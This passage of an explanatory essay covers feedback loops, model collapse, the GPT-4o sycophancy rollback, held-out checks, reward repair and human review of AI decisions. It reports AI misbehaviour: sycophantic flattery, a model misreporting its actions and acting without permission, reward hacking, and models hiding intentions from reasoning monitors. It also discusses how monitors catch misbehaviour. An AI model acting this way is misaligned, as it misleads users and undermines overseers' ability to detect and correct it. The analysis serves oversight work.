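| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with small language models on children's stories gave similar results. Error rose when new text replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept everything. Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, because performance also declined, though more slowly, with equally large sets of purely machine-written text. For images of faces, keeping the original images slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and the model stopped generating some details, such as glasses.

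*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model would with the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, 100 batches of real data would reduce the error to about 0.01, whereas one real batch and 99 synthetic ones leave it at 1.63. Keeping the original data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data add nothing useful.

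*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models trained on a growing dataset can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse is arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, and the conditions that separate them from safe ones remain unknown.

Complete collapse, where every output is the same, is probably not an immediate danger. *Position* (2025) shows that, in a simple model that keeps only the newest data, the expected number of generations before this happens grows in proportion to dataset size. With millions of examples, collapse would take far more generations than any developer has trained. Rare cases can disappear much sooner, and a developer who tracks only average performance may miss the loss.

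### Comparing the remedies

Random exploration means deciding some cases at random instead of letting the system decide them. A bank could approve a random 2 per cent of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and learn from their repayments whether its refusals were justified. It could also randomise to measure a performative effect. In the example above, if it treated one random group of borrowers as having a 0.2 chance of default and another as having a 0.6 chance, 30 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second would default. The bank would learn that raising the prediction by 0.4 raises the default rate by 0.2, which ordinary retraining would not have shown. But it would have deliberately overcharged some borrowers for the test. The telephone company could run a fairer test by sending its written explanations to a random half of the customers it expects to call back.

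Correcting for what the system did not observe takes fewer resources, but it still depends on some exploration. If a district gets 1 per cent of patrols, each crime found there has to count as 100, so a few lucky finds can distort the estimate. If the district gets no patrols, no weighting can recover the missing records. The designers also need to know each district's chance of a patrol, which is hard to work out if managers often overrule the software.

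Keeping human-made data addresses a different problem, the loss of rare cases from training sets. This data is cheap to store, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites evidence that a high enough share of real data helps to keep models stable. But old data goes out of date. The billing assistant can't learn about a tariff introduced in 2026 from conversations recorded in 2025, so the company also needs new conversations in which staff write the replies.

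Labelling machine output lets developers later filter it out of training data or limit its share. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists such filtering among the remedies for model collapse. A company can easily label what its own models write, but text from elsewhere often has no reliable label. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume developers control the loop, know which model produced the text, or already have labels. Contractors who secretly use chatbots, like those in Cox's interviews, make labelling harder because their employers record machine-written work as human-written.

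Labelling a reply as human-written or machine-written also doesn't establish its quality. The telephone company should keep a machine-written reply if its figures match the billing database and a person has found the explanation clear, and discard a human-written one that quotes the wrong tariff. It should still limit how many machine-written replies it keeps, because they may all be correct and yet include none about a customer who has died.

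## How can designers tell that the target no longer tracks the goal?

A target can keep rising while the outcome it stands for gets worse, so designers need evidence that does not come from the target. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its main warning came from a few employees who thought the model felt slightly wrong. The company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

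### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff update a model by testing many small training changes separately, combining the promising ones into a single model, and evaluating that model for release. The April version changed how the model used user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data, among other things. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing rewards.

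Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the combined model did well on most fixed test sets and in the A/B test. But no release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

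Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release. This time some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users and supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model.

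### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI could state what it had changed and tested. It was less certain about why the model became more sycophantic.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs clicks | OpenAI's knowledge of its own training |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | OpenAI's knowledge of its own tests |
| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | OpenAI's belief, from an early assessment |
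| Thumbs clicks amplified the shift | OpenAI thought this likely |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have tested the third and fourth claims by training a version of the model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. Comparing these versions would show whether one change caused the problem or several caused it together. OpenAI did not report such an experiment.

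In its first, less cautious statement a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) accordingly presents the weight given to thumbs-up clicks as a key cause. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and then over-optimised it, but he inferred this from OpenAI's account. This explanation is plausible because people often rate flattery highly, but a company that removed only the reward based on those clicks could not be sure it had fixed the problem.

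### When testers disagree with the numbers

OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers, but one objection is that impressions are unreliable. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and almost all looked good. He adds that models often feel odd and that people can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. In a study by Ou and colleagues, one professional artist gave two identical objects different scores.

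The GPT-4o case can't show how reliable testers are, because OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an account of testers disliking a model that users went on to enjoy. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious fault that doesn't show up in the numbers, and that testers complain about 6 of these and about 18 of the 90 sound updates. Only 6 of the 24 complaints, or 25 per cent, would be justified, so a company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would usually be cancelling a sound one.

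But the company could investigate instead of cancelling. If a week's work is enough to find the fault, delaying all 24 updates by a week is worthwhile as long as one bad release does more harm than four weeks of delay. OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in tone, and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have asked the old and new models the same questions from users with mistaken beliefs and counted how often each model agreed. A vague complaint can be a good reason to run another test, even though it is weak evidence for rejecting a model.

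Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. The figures above suggest that "usually" may be too strong. When the two disagree, though, it is still useful to ask whether any of the good scores measured what the testers were complaining about, and in this case none did.

### Did the promised changes last?

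After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence for them was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a voluntary trial phase for some updates, and public notes on even subtle changes. In its first statement, it had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback.

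The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the model had also scored poorly on alignment tests, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model with good scores if its testers had doubts about it.

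OpenAI's tests have continued to miss problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It caught these failures before a public release, which is an improvement on 2025. But it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

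It is also unclear how much of this caution comes from the 2025 promises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents its stronger requirements as a response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. These requirements include safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and before it can be released publicly. None of this evidence shows whether ChatGPT flatters users less than it did in 2025.

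### Comparing the target with a held-out check

The A/B test of the GPT-4o update counted the same kind of click as the update's reward. A designer can avoid this overlap by recording a measure kept out of training alongside the target and comparing how the two change. For example, the telephone company trains its billing assistant on thumbs-up ratings, but every other month an auditor picks 400 conversations at random, waits for the next bill, and records whether each customer got a true answer and paid the right amount.

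| Month | Thumbs-up ratings (target) | True answer and right payment (held-out check) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 88% |
| March | 75% | 91% |
| May | 79% | 91% |
| July | 83% | 88% |
| September | 87% | 83% |

Some gap between the target and the check is normal, because part of any gain on a measure is usually error. The first warning comes in May, when the target is still rising but the check has stopped rising, much as true quality did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

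The company should not react to every small fall. With samples of 400, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points between two months, so the three-point fall from May to July might be chance. The eight-point fall from May to September is almost certainly real.

To rule out other causes, such as a confusing new tariff, the company can keep a random 5 per cent of customers on January's version and see whether their results fall just as far.

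A check based on the next bill also gives its result late. The company can limit the damage by giving each new version to a few customers first and waiting a month before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI released its update to all users within two days, although it could have followed the small group in its A/B test for longer.

### Keeping the check out of selection

A held-out check gradually stops being independent if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the company builds 20 versions that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If an auditor reads 400 replies from each, the highest score will be about 92.8 per cent by luck. The version with that score would probably get about 90 per cent on a fresh sample.

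Larger samples reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if the auditor consistently misses the same problem. An auditor who never checks whether refunds arrive will give high marks to versions that promise refunds customers never receive. If the company always releases the version with the highest audit score, it will keep selecting for false promises, even if it never trains on the audit.

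Fixing the faults a test detects can also make the test less useful. Suppose a model has 100 faults and a test can detect 80 of them. Once developers have fixed those 80, the model passes the test, although 20 faults remain. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi raises this objection to OpenAI's response to the failures in its long-running model, and compares repeated patching to "sitting on a time bomb". Leaving known faults would be worse, so it is better to fix them and then look for others with a new test.

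The telephone company could divide its audited bills into three sets. It would train the system on the first, compare versions on the second, and test on the third only when it is ready to release a version. If that version fails on the third set, the company should replace the set before trying again. A set stays useful for more tests if the auditor reports only a pass or a fail, because developers then learn less about how to raise the score.

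Outsiders can also run the check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal models and systems. Two of these are Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR, which will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could expose blind spots that OpenAI's staff share. But if OpenAI then adjusts its models until they pass the outsiders' tests, those tests will also become part of the target.

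### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. But Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to satisfy the monitor can teach the model to hide its intentions.

OpenAI now recommends keeping monitoring separate from reward. In late September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers not to let automatic graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Monitors can still read the reasoning and alert staff, but their findings should not affect the reward. Developers could undermine this separation by training many versions of a model and keeping the one with the most innocent-looking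 reasoning, because that would also select for models that hide their intentions.

### How many cases to read

An auditor who reads too few cases may never see a fault. If a fault occurs in a share f of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of cases, n is 299. For rare faults, dividing 3 by the fault rate gives almost the same answer. The table assumes that each case takes five minutes to read.

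| Cases with the fault | Cases to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

A team could read 299 cases in a week, while reading 29,956 would take one person more than a year. But rare faults still matter in widely used systems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, so a fault that affected one in 10,000 of them would have reached 50,000 people a week.

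The figure of 299 cases also holds only if auditors recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it half the time, they need 598. OpenAI's testers were not specifically looking for sycophancy, so they may have read many flattering replies without recording a problem.

Finding one case of a fault is also easier than showing that the fault has become more common. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent of cases, at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would have to read about 2,300 cases from before the change and 2,300 from after it.

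Targeted samples can find some faults with much less work. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations concern a customer who has died, and the assistant handles a fifth of these badly. The fault affects 0.2 per cent of all conversations, so the company would have to read 1,497 random ones for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If it read only conversations about customers who had died, it would need 14. Complaints, very long conversations, questions about new tariffs and the replies with the highest scores are also worth sampling.

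An automatic monitor can also choose cases for people to read. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in one action in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million actions, it would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone reading the alerts would find a real problem in about one in 106, compared with one in 10,000 if they read actions at random. They would still miss the 5 per cent of bad actions that the monitor did not flag.

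Targeted samples reveal only the faults someone thought to look for, and they don't show how common those faults are. When OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, it said they described individual cases and should not be taken as evidence of frequency, according to The Standard. A company therefore needs random samples to estimate rates and catch unexpected faults, as well as targeted ones to find rare faults.

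OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides the company's current methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that each method has limits.

### Repairing a reward

Once designers know that a target has failed, they can replace it or correct it. Designers usually correct a reward by hand, changing it and retraining the system until the behaviour looks right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method that automates much of this work, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts with the faulty reward and a reference system, such as the one already in use. It then repeats these steps:

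1. Train a new system on the current reward.
2. Record what the new system and the reference system do.
3. Ask people to compare pairs of records, one from each system, and say which is better.
4. Learn a correction that makes the reward agree with people's choices, and add it to the original reward.
5. Train again on the corrected reward.

The fourth step follows two rules. The correction should stay close to zero where the original reward already matched people's judgements. Where they differed, the correction should preferably lower the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one.

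The second rule matters because people's choices are usually consistent with more than one correction. Suppose the billing assistant can handle a disputed charge in three ways, and the reference system always passes the customer to staff.

| Response | True value | Original reward | Lower the worse score | Raise the better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise a refund that never arrives | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
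| Explain the charge and correct any error | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pass the customer to staff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Training on the original reward leads the assistant to promise false refunds. When people compare the two responses, they prefer passing the customer to staff, as the reference system does. The method can correct the reward to match this preference in two ways. If it lowers the score for false promises, the assistant will next try explaining the charge, which is the best response. If it raises the score for passing customers to staff, the assistant will copy the reference system and never try anything better.

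The method can still stop too early. Suppose there were a fourth response with a true value of 10 and a reward of 7. After the first correction, the assistant would explain the charge, and people would prefer this to the reference. The reward would already rank the two responses the same way, so the method would change nothing and the assistant would not discover the fourth response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that include error-free judgements, the version they tested produces a system that does at least as well as the reference once the system's behaviour stops changing between rounds. They also analyse a variant that compares other pairs of systems when the usual pair would provide too little information. Under different simplifying assumptions, the average gap between the systems this variant tries and the best possible system shrinks towards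 zero over many rounds.

Researchers tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and on a game about watering tomatoes. Each began with a faulty reward. In the traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, and the trained cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles couldn't join. In the insulin simulation, the reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

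In all four tests, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a new reward from scratch with the same number of comparisons. The researchers first ran each method three times and later added six more runs. With nine runs, their method was significantly better than every alternative at some stage of each test except traffic. No alternative was significantly better in any test once the comparisons had begun.

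These results are weak evidence of how well real people could repair a reward. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, which a real designer does not have. Each record in the insulin test covers 5,760 steps, so a person would find it hard to compare two of them. Results in the tomato game got worse when the researchers made the judgements much noisier, so that accuracy on a pair previously judged correctly 90 per cent of the time fell to 75 per cent. The method also failed in that game when it started from a random reward, so designers need a first attempt that is at least partly right.

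A repair also doesn't last indefinitely. When the researchers trained a new system for much longer on the repaired insulin reward, its results eventually got worse. The repaired reward is still a proxy, so designers should keep comparing it with a held-out check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test language models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for something like the billing assistant.

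### Rolling back

A faulty system may stay in use while it is being repaired. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem with the new system prompt, which it could change in one night. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder, free users got the old version back before paying users.

To roll back, a company has to keep the previous version ready to run. The telephone company would also need to update that version's price list, or customers would get old tariffs. A rollback doesn't correct the target, so if the company trains its next version on the same reward, it may well get the same problem again.

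Restoring the old model does not undo what the new one did. If the assistant falsely promised refunds for a week, the company has to find those customers and pay them or explain the mistake. It should also remove that week's thumbs-up ratings from its training data, since users gave many of them in response to false promises.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

When OpenAI's testers raised doubts, the company had no rule for how much those doubts should count, though it did have rules for more extreme dangers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published ten days before the GPT-4o release finished, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its High or Critical capability threshold. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, so it did not cover flattery.

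By late 2026 OpenAI also wanted stopping rules during training, and argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that its guidelines include blocking thresholds linked to whether models recognise that they are being tested, and describe an alert system that contacts a member of staff and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. An automatic pause is useful because nobody has to argue for delaying the launch before it takes effect.

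According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, and companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass one. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also does not show whether a model's target still tracks the goal, so a company could use these thresholds to decide when to look more carefully, but not to replace a held-out check.

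A company can also abandon a rule that it set for itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. Some cited their competitors' actions. OpenAI has since paused training, so a company that weakens its pledge may still pause, but its decision is harder to predict.

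The telephone company's rule can be much simpler. It could restore the previous version if the new version's audit score falls below the earlier level by more than a margin set in advance. If it audits monthly and chooses a margin that chance alone would exceed only 2.5 per cent of the time, it would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one needless rollback over 12 audits. Drawing a second random sample to confirm each fall before acting would reduce that chance to below 1 per cent. For serious harm, such as demanding money from a customer who owes nothing, the company should pause the new version at the first confirmed case and use the old one while it investigates.

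## When should a person review an individual decision?

A person should review a decision when the loss that the review is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. A reviewer can also replace a right decision with a wrong one, so the calculation has to include that harm. Review is worthwhile if

p × k × L − (1 − p) × w × H > C

Here p is the chance that the system is wrong, k is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each error. w is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, H is the loss from each of those reversals, and C is the cost of the review.

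Suppose the telephone company lets its billing assistant settle disputed charges. The assistant gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and each error costs £500 on average in refunds, complaints and lost customers. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = £6 per case. If the reviewer also overturns 3 per cent of the correct decisions, and each of these mistakes costs £50, the loss is 0.98 × 0.03 × 50 = £1.47 per case. The review is therefore worth about £4.50 per case, which would pay for 15 minutes of work at £18 an hour.

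This reviewer raises the company's share of wrong decisions from 2 per cent to 3.7 per cent by overturning more right decisions than wrong ones. Review is still worthwhile because the new mistakes cost much less than the ones the reviewer corrects, but a manager who tracked only accuracy would end it.

### Irreversible and rare losses

The result changes a lot with the size of the loss and with whether anyone can undo it.

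| Decision | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented | Harm from wrong changes | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed charge | 2% | £500 | £6.00 | £1.47 | £4.53 |
| Disputed charge, if customers notice errors and get their money back | 2% | £50 | £0.60 | £1.47 | −£0.87 |
| Cutting off a phone line | 0.1% | £20,000 | £12.00 | £1.50 | £10.50 |

In the second row, even a free review does more harm than good. In the third, the assistant is wrong only a twentieth as often, but a customer who can't call an ambulance may suffer harm that a refund can't undo. The company might do even better by making the decision reversible. If it warns the customer a week before cutting off their phone line, the customer can point out a mistake.

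Rare losses are easy to underestimate. The £500 average could come from 99 errors in 100 that cost £100 each and one that costs £40,100. A £40,100 error would then occur once in 5,000 decisions, and an audit of 5,000 decisions would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If it found none, the company would conclude that errors cost £100, value a review at −£0.27 and stop reviewing. It should therefore estimate the worst losses separately, based on what the assistant can do, and require review of any decision that could cause them, whatever the audit finds.

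### Passing on the doubtful cases

Most reviews are wasted when 98 decisions in 100 are already right, so it helps if the system can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong. Chow (1957) studied this problem in machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

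*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a choice between two answers. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80 per cent. The system doesn't have to distinguish an 88 per cent chance from a 96 per cent chance, because it would answer in both cases. If passing a case to staff costs the telephone company £10 and an error costs £500, c is 10/500, or 0.02, so the assistant should pass on any case with more than a 2 per cent chance of error.

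Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, as if staff were equally good at every kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the model should decide despite its low confidence. In the paper's alternative, called learning to defer, the system learns from past cases where the person does well or badly, and gives each new case to the model or the person, whichever is likely to do better. The paper proves that Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is always the same.

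Suppose the billing assistant and the staff have these records:

| Question | Share of questions | Assistant right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current balance | 80% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Part-month charge | 10% | 85% | 97% |
| Discontinued tariff | 10% | 70% | 60% |

The assistant alone would answer 95.1 per cent of questions correctly, and staff alone 94.1 per cent. If the assistant passes on every question where its confidence is below 90 per cent, staff get the last two kinds of question and overall accuracy is 95.3 per cent. If it passes on only questions about part-month charges, accuracy is 96.3 per cent. Neither the assistant nor staff are good at questions about discontinued tariffs, and the company would gain more from finding the old price lists than from any rule about who answers.

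Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train such a system, in which "pass this on" is one more answer the model can choose. They tested it on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated person whose mistakes were modelled on those of real people. The simulated person alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. The model classified about half the photographs itself and got 99.2 per cent of those right. With an older method, which estimated the model's confidence and the person's separately, the model classified 79 per cent of the photographs, and the combined accuracy was 95.1 per cent, no better than the person alone.

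A combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. In another of their tests, a classifier for hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The simulated reviewer had a gap of 3 points, but when the older method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45. The company should therefore check the combined system's error rates for each group of customers, even if it has already checked the assistant and the staff separately.

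Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends deferral to several experts, each with a different cost. These experts may be people or other models. The telephone company could send tariff questions to a larger model and enquiries about bereavements to trained staff.

### Errors made with confidence

All these methods fail if the system can't identify when it is likely to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes separate refusal thresholds for different classes.

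Suppose the billing assistant reports 99 per cent confidence on questions about a new tariff but gets only 80 per cent of them right. None of these cases would reach staff under the 2 per cent rule, though each carries an expected loss of £100. A separate threshold for the new tariff would send them all to staff, but the company first needs to discover the problem by auditing a random sample of high-confidence cases.

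Customers need a way to request human review themselves, because the system sometimes lacks a fact that matters to the decision. If a shop manager promised a customer a discount and never recorded it, the assistant has no data to suggest that the full charge is wrong. A person could phone the shop to check, but the assistant can't estimate from the bill how much that would help.

### Do people improve an AI system's decisions?

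The calculation at the start assumed that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone.

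The outcome depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were, adding AI produced a gain over both of 0.46. When the AI was, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

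A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review works best on tasks that a company's staff already do well, where it is least urgently needed, and becomes less valuable as the AI improves.

These averages may not hold for review in general. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. It also used each experiment's own measure of performance, which could miss the benefit of someone like the billing reviewer, who makes more mistakes but reduces losses. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance, and their average gain was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

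Medical trials with language models have given similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone.

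Current models are much better than GPT-4, so the gap between a model alone and a doctor using one may well be wider now. But written cases leave out most of what a doctor learns by examining a patient, and that is where a person would add the most.

### Automation bias

One reason people add so little is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

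| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the telephone company's reviewer caught only 20 per cent of errors, as the least experienced readers did, a review would be worth about £0.50 instead of £4.50. For a £3 review to cover its cost, the reviewer would have to catch at least 45 per cent of errors.

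Other experiments found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), and corrected an error after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations.

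Part of the difference comes from how often the AI was wrong. In the lung trial, it was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so pathologists had few bad suggestions to follow. By the strictest definition, they adopted a harmful error 12 times, which is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those where the AI was wrong. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers resist errors should use the rate among wrong predictions, because the rate among all observations will be low whenever the AI is rarely wrong.

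People can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure. This is close to learning to defer, and it avoids asking a person to approve many answers that are nearly always right.

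### False cheating alerts at Duolingo

Duolingo, which sells an online English test, ran a more realistic experiment on its own reviewers. Angel Ortmann Lee, an engineer there, describes it in the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (2026). The company's software flags unusual typing that may mean someone is copying a text, and trained proctors then check the video. Researchers took old sessions in which nobody had cheated, attached invented alerts to them, and slipped them into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors consistently scored above 90 per cent on the company's accuracy checks, but they upheld half of the invented alerts.

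Duolingo then changed its instructions to describe alerts as preliminary and require proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one. Proctors rejected 71 per cent of invented alerts, up from 50 per cent, but they also rejected 13 per cent of genuine alerts, up from 9 per cent. The two sets of instructions were tested one after the other and not on randomly chosen groups, so something else may have contributed to the change.

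Suppose 20 alerts in 100 are false. Under the old instructions, proctors would wrongly accuse ten people and miss about seven cheats. Under the new ones, they would wrongly accuse about six and miss about ten. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, but a falsely accused person can lose a university place or a visa, so the change is probably worthwhile.

The new instructions would also make upheld alerts more accurate as training data. If Duolingo used every alert that a proctor upheld as an example of cheating, about 12 per cent of the examples would be false alarms about honest people under the old instructions, and 8 per cent under the new ones.

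Lee points out that review can also corrupt feedback when a single question combines two judgements. If the software detects headphones but the proctor sees a hearing aid, the proctor should not penalise the person. When the only question is "flag this session?", the proctor answers no, and the software records a detection error even though it correctly spotted something in the ear. Duolingo therefore asks separately whether the detection was correct and whether it amounts to a violation. The telephone company should likewise ask separately whether the assistant calculated a late fee correctly and whether the company should waive it.

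### Asking for the person's answer first

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order with 46 doctors working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

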